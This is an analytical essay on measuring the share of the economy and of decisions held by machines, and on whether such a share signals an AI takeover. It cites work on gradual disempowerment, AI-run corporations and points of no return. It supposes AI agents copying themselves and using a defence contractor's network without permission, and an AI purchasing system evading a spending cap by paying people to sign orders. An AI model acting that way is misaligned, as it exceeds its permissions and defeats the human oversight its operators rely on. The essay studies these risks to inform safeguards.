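Suppose a translation agency handles 1,000 documents a year. AI translates 800 easy ones for $1 each, and the agency sells them for $10 each. People translate 200 difficult ones for $100 each, and the agency sells those for $150 each. The agency's sales are $38,000. The AI supplier receives $800, of which $700 is value added, and the agency buys nothing else.

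| Method | AI share |
|---|---|
| AI supplier's value added, out of the agency's sales | 2% |
| AI's share of translation costs | 4% |
| The same, pricing AI's work at human rates | 80% |
| Sales lost if the AI disappeared overnight | 21% |

The cost share is low because AI is cheap, and it would fall further if the price dropped to 10 cents. Pricing AI's work at human rates corrects for this but overstates its value, because most clients who pay $10 for a translation would not pay $100. Korinek and McKelvey expect the gap between the two measures to narrow if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, since buyers would then compare its price with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. The AI share of GDP could then rise abruptly, though machines might already have been doing much of the work for years.

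Lost output is the most natural meaning of dependence on AI, but the amount lost varies with how long people have to adjust. Given a year, the agency could hire more translators and keep any clients willing to pay for them. The shares also need not add up to 100%. If every document needed both an AI draft and a human check, removing either would stop all sales, so AI and people would each have a share of 100%.

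Estimates of AI's effect on whole economies are still unsettled. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*, reports that figure as an unofficial estimate from Goldman Sachs. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find only small effects on productivity so far. Korinek and McKelvey's upper limit is much higher, at 2 percentage points added to real US GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025, but it assumes that all the improvement in AI passed straight into final goods.

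Economists disagree about the economic effect of building data centres. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, estimates of AI spending's contribution to US growth in 2025 range from zero to 92%, largely because economists treat imported equipment differently.

The island method is the best of the three for a regular statistic, since its AI share, the labour share and the share of other capital can add up to 100%. Like the share of spending on machines, it needs a physical quantity alongside it, such as the amount of work AI does.

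### Why the labour share is a poor substitute

Governments already publish the share of income that goes to labour, but this share can fall without machines gaining. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the US labour share about 19% below its 1960 peak, a relative fall such as from 65% to 53%. The paper attributes the fall first to globalisation and automation and later to "superstar" firms, which earn large profits with few workers. Most of it happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Kulveit and colleagues, using a different data series, describe the US labour share as remarkably stable for over a century, so the trend depends on the source.

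The labour share can move without any change in what machines do. Higher rents or oil prices raise the income of landlords or oil companies and lower labour's share. AI can also take over work without lowering labour's share. If doctors let an AI system make their diagnoses but keep their jobs and salaries, the accounts still record those salaries as labour income.

A low labour share isn't always bad for people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which it falls towards zero but people still live well on dividends or government payments. They call this relative disempowerment, because people would be richer but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces. The labour share could also be the same in a country where everyone owned an equal part of the robots as in one where ten families owned them all.

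### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though another of its posts puts their share at about two-thirds. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total.

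These are estimates of who controls the chips in a broad sense, since Epoch AI doesn't apply strict legal or financial criteria. It may attribute a data centre to one technology company when outside investors own part of it. It also counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that those two companies and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so a ranking by use would look quite different from one by ownership.

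Under either ranking, the machines' own share is zero. Google's chips belong to Google, which belongs to its shareholders. The 71% is evidence that a few companies have a great deal of power, and it would matter in a takeover if those companies lost control of what they own. But the rise from 63% to 71% happened entirely among human-owned companies, so it isn't a gain for machines.

### Companies run by AI agents

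In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, that would bring machines closer to owning property. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Identifiable people would own it, but AI systems would run it.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key that gave it full authority over the company's assets. It could give other AI systems more limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check the permission instead of asking which AI was using it. Every action would leave a signed record that investigators could trace to the company and its human owners.

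Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to solve a problem that also affects any attempt to measure machines by counting them. In their example, someone asks an AI agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Months later, investigators find that one of them has used a defence contractor's network without permission. It is hard to tell which agent did it, or even how many agents there were. The original and its copies could count as eighteen agents, or as one because they share a goal.

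They list six reasons why counting is hard:

- Copies of one model can work together as a swarm.
- Models from different companies can cooperate as closely as copies do.
- An agent can persist while updates replace its parts one by one.
- Some agents exist for minutes and others for years.
- A copy may carry over only the model, or also its instructions and memories.
- Outsiders can see what an agent does but can't reliably see its goals.

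This problem need not affect a total. If the eighteen agents control $18,000 between them, that sum is the same whether one agent controls all of it or each controls $1,000. But the number of AIs and their average wealth have no clear value. The comparison of 2,500 computers with 300 people was possible only because someone could count them by walking around the office.

The A-corp would replace a count of agents with a count of legal entities. Arbel and colleagues expect each entity to come to act much like a single agent. They argue that AI systems need money and computing to achieve their goals, so a manager would be careful to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. This is plausible as a tendency, but ordinary companies face similar pressure, and many survive for decades with departments that work against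 each other.

Successful A-corps could grow rich, and Arbel and colleagues address the fear that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that without A-corps, the gains from automation may well go to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps and distribute the proceeds, and the tax might discourage work less than taxes on people do, since AI may not care about leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors or limit the size of A-corps that have not proved trustworthy.

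This answer relies on governments continuing to act for their citizens, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its people and have less reason to represent them. Redistribution would then move the problem from the economy to politics. Arbel and colleagues are right that A-corps would make machine-run wealth easier to see and tax, but that doesn't guarantee that the revenue reaches the public.

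Human owners could still take an A-corp's profits or close it down. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might reward a productive AI manager by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. This would be much like a salary, although a person would still legally own everything.

Legal ownership would be a poor warning sign even if A-corps spread. A corporation isn't a machine in the usual sense, so machines' share of legal ownership would still be zero if A-corps held every factory and bank account on Earth.

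### What the law allows in 2026

A-corps remain a proposal. Delaware's corporate law requires directors to be natural persons, so an AI cannot sit on the board. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern through software, and Arbel and colleagues think the A-corp would be a modest step from there. Some lawyers think existing law lets software go further than this. Arbel and colleagues cite Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2019 that private agreements could put autonomous software in control of a legal entity, and Lynn LoPucki, who wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because they would be useful mostly for crime.

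Software can control money without legally owning it, roughly as an employee with a company card does. A cryptocurrency network checks whether a payment carries a valid digital signature, but not who or what produced it. An AI agent that holds the key to a digital wallet can therefore spend the contents without a bank account or a person's approval.

The difference between owning money and controlling it would matter most if the agent had the only key. Suppose a developer puts $10,000 into a wallet, gives the key to an agent and deletes every other copy. The law would probably still treat the money as the developer's, but the agent would control all of it, and the developer could no longer spend it or take it back.

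### Measuring decisions

Kulveit and colleagues' suggestions about corporate decisions and unsupervised spending can give very different results. If a board approves one merger worth $1 billion and an AI system makes 10,000 purchases of $1,000 each, the AI makes 99.99% of the decisions but directs only 1% of the money. Counting by value seems better, because it doesn't treat an order for paper clips as equal to a merger. One could then define:

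decision share = A / (A + H)

A is the value of the resources that machines allocate in a year without a person approving the particular case, and H is the value that people allocate or approve. The table applies these definitions to an imaginary company that spends $100 million a year.

| Spending | $ million | How it is decided |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 40 | Managers decide |
| Online advertising | 30 | Software bids in automatic auctions |
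| Stock | 20 | Software reorders when shelves run low |
| Equipment | 10 | AI recommends and a manager signs |

Software allocates the advertising and stock budgets, so the decision share is 50%. But the stock software may only be following a manager's rule, such as ordering 100 more boxes when 20 are left. If that counts as the manager's decision, the share falls to 30%. The same question arises on a much larger scale with index funds, which buy whatever shares their index contains. A formula directs that money without anyone approving each purchase, but people wouldn't call that a machine takeover. It would be sensible to report money directed by fixed rules separately from money directed by software that chooses among options nobody spelled out in advance.

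Fast trading would also distort the total. A program that buys and sells the same $1 million of shares 500 times a day allocates $1 billion a day when measured by turnover, though it never controls more than about $1 million. For trading, the average amount a program controls is a better measure than its turnover.

### Approval in name only

The company could quickly reduce its decision share to zero by hiring a clerk to approve every advertisement and stock order. With 5,000 orders a day, the clerk would have less than six seconds for each. The money would still go where the software chose, but a person would have approved all of it.

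Companies would have good reason to do this if the law required human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues list such requirements among their possible remedies but warn that firms may still hand authority to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". The signed records that A-corps would keep could show how much each AI system was allowed to spend, but a human signature in them wouldn't show whether anyone had read the order.

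Counting how often reviewers say no doesn't solve the problem, because a reviewer may approve everything simply because the software makes few mistakes. A better test is to slip in some orders that are clearly wrong and see how many the reviewer catches. If N is the value that people approve on a machine's recommendation and d is the fraction of planted errors they catch, the adjusted value allocated by machines is:

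adjusted A = A + (1 − d) × N

Suppose the equipment manager catches half of the planted errors. Before the company hires the clerk, the adjusted value is 50 + 0.5 × 10, or $55 million, which is 55% of spending. The clerk then takes over the other $50 million but catches only 4% of the errors, so the adjusted value becomes 0.96 × 50 + 0.5 × 10, or $53 million. The share falls from 55% to 53% instead of from 50% to zero, which is much closer to the real change.

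The adjustment misses influence that comes before the approval. If an AI system narrows 200 suppliers to three and a manager carefully picks one, the manager may catch every planted error among the three and never learn that a better supplier was among the other 197. Testers could put some of the rejected suppliers back on the list and see whether the choice changes, but doing this for more than a sample of decisions would be slow and expensive.

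People also approve each other's work without reading it. A board may pass a budget after discussing it for an hour, though the finance department spent months preparing it. A high adjusted share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many planted errors the same reviewers would have caught when human staff wrote the recommendations. Companies that still rely on human staff could run that test now, while they can still collect a baseline.

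## Does a large machine share amount to a takeover?

Anyone who treats a high machine share as evidence of a takeover relies on an argument with four premises:

1. Machines and living things draw on the same limited resources.
2. Whatever machines take, living things lose.
3. A large enough machine share shows that the world's development now favours machines.
4. A world in that state is one that machines have taken over.

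Tyler states the first premise. He never states the second, but competition would be harmless without it. He implies the last two when he closes by asking when viewers would agree that "the primary focus of development of the biosphere" had shifted to machines. The first two premises hold for some resources and some living things, but the last two are weaker.

### Competition for resources

Machines and living things hardly compete for matter, because people make nearly all their objects from rock and minerals, as Elhacham and colleagues point out. They compete more for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future of "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. If AI systems could earn more than people from a hectare of land or a unit of energy, they would outbid people for it. Food and housing could then become unaffordable even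 as the economy produced more overall.

Machines are far from occupying that much land. If solar farms averaging 10 W per square metre supplied all the electricity that the IEA projects for data centres in 2030, they would cover about 11,000 square kilometres, an area equal to less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. But a thousandfold increase in electricity use would require an area equal to two-thirds of that cropland.

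The second premise has been false for people so far. According to Galbraith and colleagues, no more than a few million people could have food, drinking water or shelter without the technosphere. If so, removing it would kill more than 99.9% of people rather than return its resources to them. The estimate covers all artefacts, including wells and houses, so machines account for only part of this support.

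Wild mammals have fared much worse. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that the world's mammals now contain about 0.17 Gt of carbon, roughly four times the 0.04 Gt they contained before people transformed the planet. People and livestock account for all of the increase, while the mass of wild mammals fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. The prehistoric figures are rough, but they show that wild mammals declined even though the total was not fixed, since people and livestock gained about five times as much as wild mammals lost. Machines could displace other species as people and livestock did, so the second premise can be false for people and true for other species.

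A defender of the argument could reply that machines that now work with people may later compete with them. American farmers kept more horses as the railways spread, because crops still had to be hauled to the station. Tractors and trucks then replaced most of the horses within a few decades. Machines could likewise stop supporting people once they can operate without human help. This is a fair warning, but the machine share would be a poor predictor of that change, because machinery was growing both when it created work for horses and when it replaced them.

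### What the machines are for

The obvious objection to the third premise is that people build most machines to serve people. The best reply is that the purpose of each machine doesn't show where the whole system is heading. Galbraith and colleagues note that the technosphere supports its own growth, because more equipment lets people extract and process materials faster. They find that its growth of more than 3% a year since 1900 fits a self-reinforcing process. They add that Haff chose the word "technosphere" to suggest a process that has partly swept people along.

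*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen with AI. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that allow it. Once AI sets the pace of business, managers need still more AI to keep up. Each step saves time or money, so the process can continue even if nobody wants the final result.

This reply weakens the objection but doesn't prove the premise. Money in a savings account also compounds, and the saver can still spend it. The share of the machines' output that goes into making more machines would be more informative. Suppose that machines produce 100 units a year, of which 20 go into new machines and 80 reach people. If output later grew tenfold and 80% of it went into new machines, people would receive a smaller share but a larger amount, 200 units instead of 80. Whether that change favours machines depends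 on whether proportions or amounts matter more.

### Small shares and great power

Human beings are the clearest counterexample to the fourth premise. They make up about 0.01% of the world's biomass, or 0.06 Gt of carbon out of 550 Gt, yet they dominate the planet. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that termites weigh about as much as people, and that a single species of Antarctic krill weighs nearly as much. Livestock outweigh people and make up about 60% of the mass of all mammals, but farmers decide when they breed and die.

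People also greatly affected other species long before the human population reached billions. They contributed to the extinction of about half of all large land mammal species between roughly 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Someone who measured humans' share of the world's total animal mass at the start of that period would have had little reason to expect this.

Political scientists have a similar problem measuring the power of countries. In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, Kitchen (2026) describes the "vehicle fallacy", the mistake of treating the resources that can produce power as power itself. A bottle of whiskey can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and the effect depends on the drinker. Soldiers and money likewise produce different results in different conflicts.

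Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross measures such as population and GDP give a false picture of a country's power, and that analysts should subtract its liabilities from its assets. The same applies to machines. A data centre has a lot of equipment, but it depends on technicians, spare parts and a power grid that people run. After subtracting what it needs from people, its net resources are much smaller than its gross resources. Its net resources would grow if robots took over the maintenance, even if the equipment stayed the same.

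The defender's best answer is that body mass is the wrong thing to count. People are 0.01% of biomass, but they use about a quarter of plant growth on land and direct nearly all of the technosphere's 20 TW, so a share based on what they control would have shown their dominance. This is right, and it is a reason to measure machines' decisions rather than their mass. But it defends the fourth premise only by replacing a share of resources with a share of control, and a large share of control is close to what "takeover" means.

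### Three imagined worlds

Few people would call it a takeover if machines made up 99% of the economy by mass, energy and output but obeyed human voters. In such a world, if the voters decided to switch off half of the machines, those machines would shut down.

In a second world, five data centres direct every government, because ministers always follow the data centres' advice. If each uses 1 GW, together they use 0.6% of the power used by data centres and human bodies combined. Most people would call this a takeover, though it would barely change any statistic on mass or energy.

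The second case, in which an AI influences a government, could cost even less. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that a single very capable AI might become the power behind a political faction while costing a million dollars a day to run, or $365 million a year, which is about 0.0003% of world output. Influencing a government might not require AI that is cheaper than human workers, as automating the whole economy would.

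The first world is less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need their people's taxes, and the same worry applies to states that no longer need human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In an economy that is 99% machine, people would have lost most of that leverage, and their control would depend on the machines continuing to obey. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how formal authority could survive after effective influence has gone. A large machine share is therefore a reason to check whether votes still have any effect, perhaps by having voters order something that the machines advise against. Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games and stress tests for a similar purpose, because governments often misjudge what their advantages will achieve.

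In a third scenario, everyone gets richer while the human share of income falls towards zero. Suppose people start with 60% of all income. Total income grows by 10% a year for 50 years, people's income grows by 2% a year, and the population stays the same. Each person's income ends up 2.7 times as high, but the human share falls to 1.4%.

Whether a large machine share amounts to a takeover depends on what people can still do with their money. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

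People in the third world could also lose things they now take for granted. If rent on the world's land always takes a tenth of total income, people could at first rent all of it for a sixth of their income. After 50 years, their entire income would rent only 14% of it. They could afford more of anything that machines produce cheaply, but less land. This is probably the strongest reason to care about the share even when living standards are rising.

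*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful influence. It notes that a single score doesn't show how that influence is distributed. If a few owners commanded all the machines, the score might be well above zero even though almost everyone would be powerless.

### Tyler's 90% and 99%

Tyler's two thresholds are hard to compare because the 90% refers to the mass in the biosphere and the 99% to *civilisation*. Machines weighed about 13 Gt around 2019. To reach 90% against the dry mass of all life, they would have to weigh about 9,900 Gt, or 760 times as much, which would take almost 160 years at 4.3% growth a year. The share would also reach 90% if machines stayed at 13 Gt and more than 99.8% of living matter died. A 90% share could therefore mean either a world extremely crowded with machines or one that is almost lifeless.

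The threshold for civilisation might be very close or very far away, depending on what "civilisation" includes. Machines made up about 97% of the combined mass of people and machines around 2019, but about 1% if buildings and roads are also counted.

Even with clear definitions, reaching a 90% or 99% share does not in itself give machines any new control. A party that wins just over half the seats in a legislature can pass laws because the rules allow it, but no such rule applies when machines reach a certain tonnage. Machines probably supplied more than 90% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1869, and the factories' owners were still in charge.

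A change in method could also push the share past a threshold suddenly. When Nigeria's statisticians updated the basis of their GDP figures in 2014, the recorded economy grew by 89%. Kitchen points out that many formulas for national power would imply the country had become almost twice as powerful. Combining several machine shares into one index wouldn't help, because someone would have to decide how many tonnes count as much as one decision. Kitchen considers such weights essentially arbitrary for countries, and they would be no better for machines.

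A threshold would be less arbitrary if something changed when machines crossed it. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as a research priority. One candidate is the point at which machines can build, power and repair themselves without people. Until then, a general strike would eventually stop them. Machines could reach this point at almost any share of mass or energy. Humanity crossed the opposite threshold long ago, when most people became unable to survive without their artefacts, and that didn't amount to a takeover.

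### Levels, trends and points of no return

A trend in the machine share is usually a better warning sign than its level. Suppose machines make 60% of one country's decisions by value and have done so for 20 years. In another country they make 10%, but the share doubles every year. The first country has had time to find out whether its arrangements work, while the second will reach 80% in three years. Trends also depend less on definitions than levels do, provided statisticians keep the definitions the same.

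Both can miss the moment that matters most. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that forecasters should date a takeover by the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to change what happens next. This could come years before any AI openly governs. He gives three examples:

- Developers have a superhuman AI safely contained but don't know how to make its goals match human ones, and rivals are about to build and release their own.
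- Weaker AI systems are spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- Persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can't be brought to take the risk seriously.

Only the second example requires machines to have a noticeable share of the economy.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for others to prevent their dominance. World economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850, so anyone who waited for it to do so would have been about 150 years late. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that growth could also accelerate before the point of no return.

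A point of no return is much harder to measure than a trend. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting, which looks for patterns in repeated measurements, might give earlier warning once researchers have defined the problem more clearly. Such methods could work for tracking how often commanders overrule an AI's advice, but would be much less useful if the data tracked only the weight of military computers.

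*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes having little influence now from having lost it permanently. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. Two countries with the same machine share and the same trend could therefore differ in whether their people can regain influence. The most direct way to find out is to try reversing some of the automation on a small scale.

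### How people could game the measure

If a government set a limit on the machine share, companies and officials would have an incentive to lower the measured share without changing who was in control. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value is lost by limiting AI, the harder people will try to get around the limit.

Some ways of evading a limit on the machine share would be easy. Suppose a country has 40 million tonnes of machines and 50 million tonnes of animals, a machine share of 44%, and the government sets a limit of 40%. Farmers could meet it by adding 10 million tonnes of cattle. The machines would be as powerful as before, and wild animals would probably lose land to the cattle. Companies could also move their servers abroad or buy lighter ones. A limit on decisions made by machines would be harder to evade, but people could approve machines' recommendations without reading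 them. AI systems might also help evade the limits. For example, a purchasing system with a cap on its unsupervised spending could pay people to sign for the rest.

Measures can also mislead people who aren't trying to cheat. When Robert McNamara was US secretary of defense, the military used counts of enemy dead as a key measure of progress in the Vietnam War, and this distorted its decisions. Kitchen gives the milder example of a FitBit owner, who can end up pursuing a daily step count and stop thinking about what it means to be healthy. A government that had kept the machine share at 39% for ten years might similarly stop asking whether its ministers still understood the advice they were following.

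Statisticians could make gaming harder by publishing several measures, since adding cattle doesn't change the share of decisions. They could also check a random sample of companies without warning. Publishing the shares without attaching limits or penalties would probably help most, because people would have less reason to distort them. But governments may then ignore them.

### What a share can still record

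A machine share can show how much people depend on machines, even when it doesn't show who is in charge. Machines do perhaps ten times as much physical work as the world's population could, so people couldn't do all that work themselves. This dependence doesn't put machines in charge, but it does mean that people couldn't switch them all off if something went wrong.

Shares can also show how quickly dependence is growing, and so how long people have to prepare. A hospital that goes from 10% to 90% automated diagnosis over 30 years can train new doctors and find out which skills they still need. If the same change takes three years, it may be complete before students who started medical school when it began have graduated.

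A share is less useful for judging how difficult reversal would be, because it measures how much work people would have to take back but not how much of it they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues expect reversal to become harder as people lose the skills to take back control and as essential services come to rely on AI. They compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

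Suppose driverless trucks make 90% of the deliveries in each of two cities. One city keeps manual controls in its trucks and pays 1,000 people to practise driving them, so it could restore 70% of its deliveries within a week of a shutdown. The other does neither and could restore 5%. Yearly drills would reveal this difference and any later changes. If the first city stopped paying its drivers to practise, its machine share would stay at 90%, but going back to human drivers would become harder every year.
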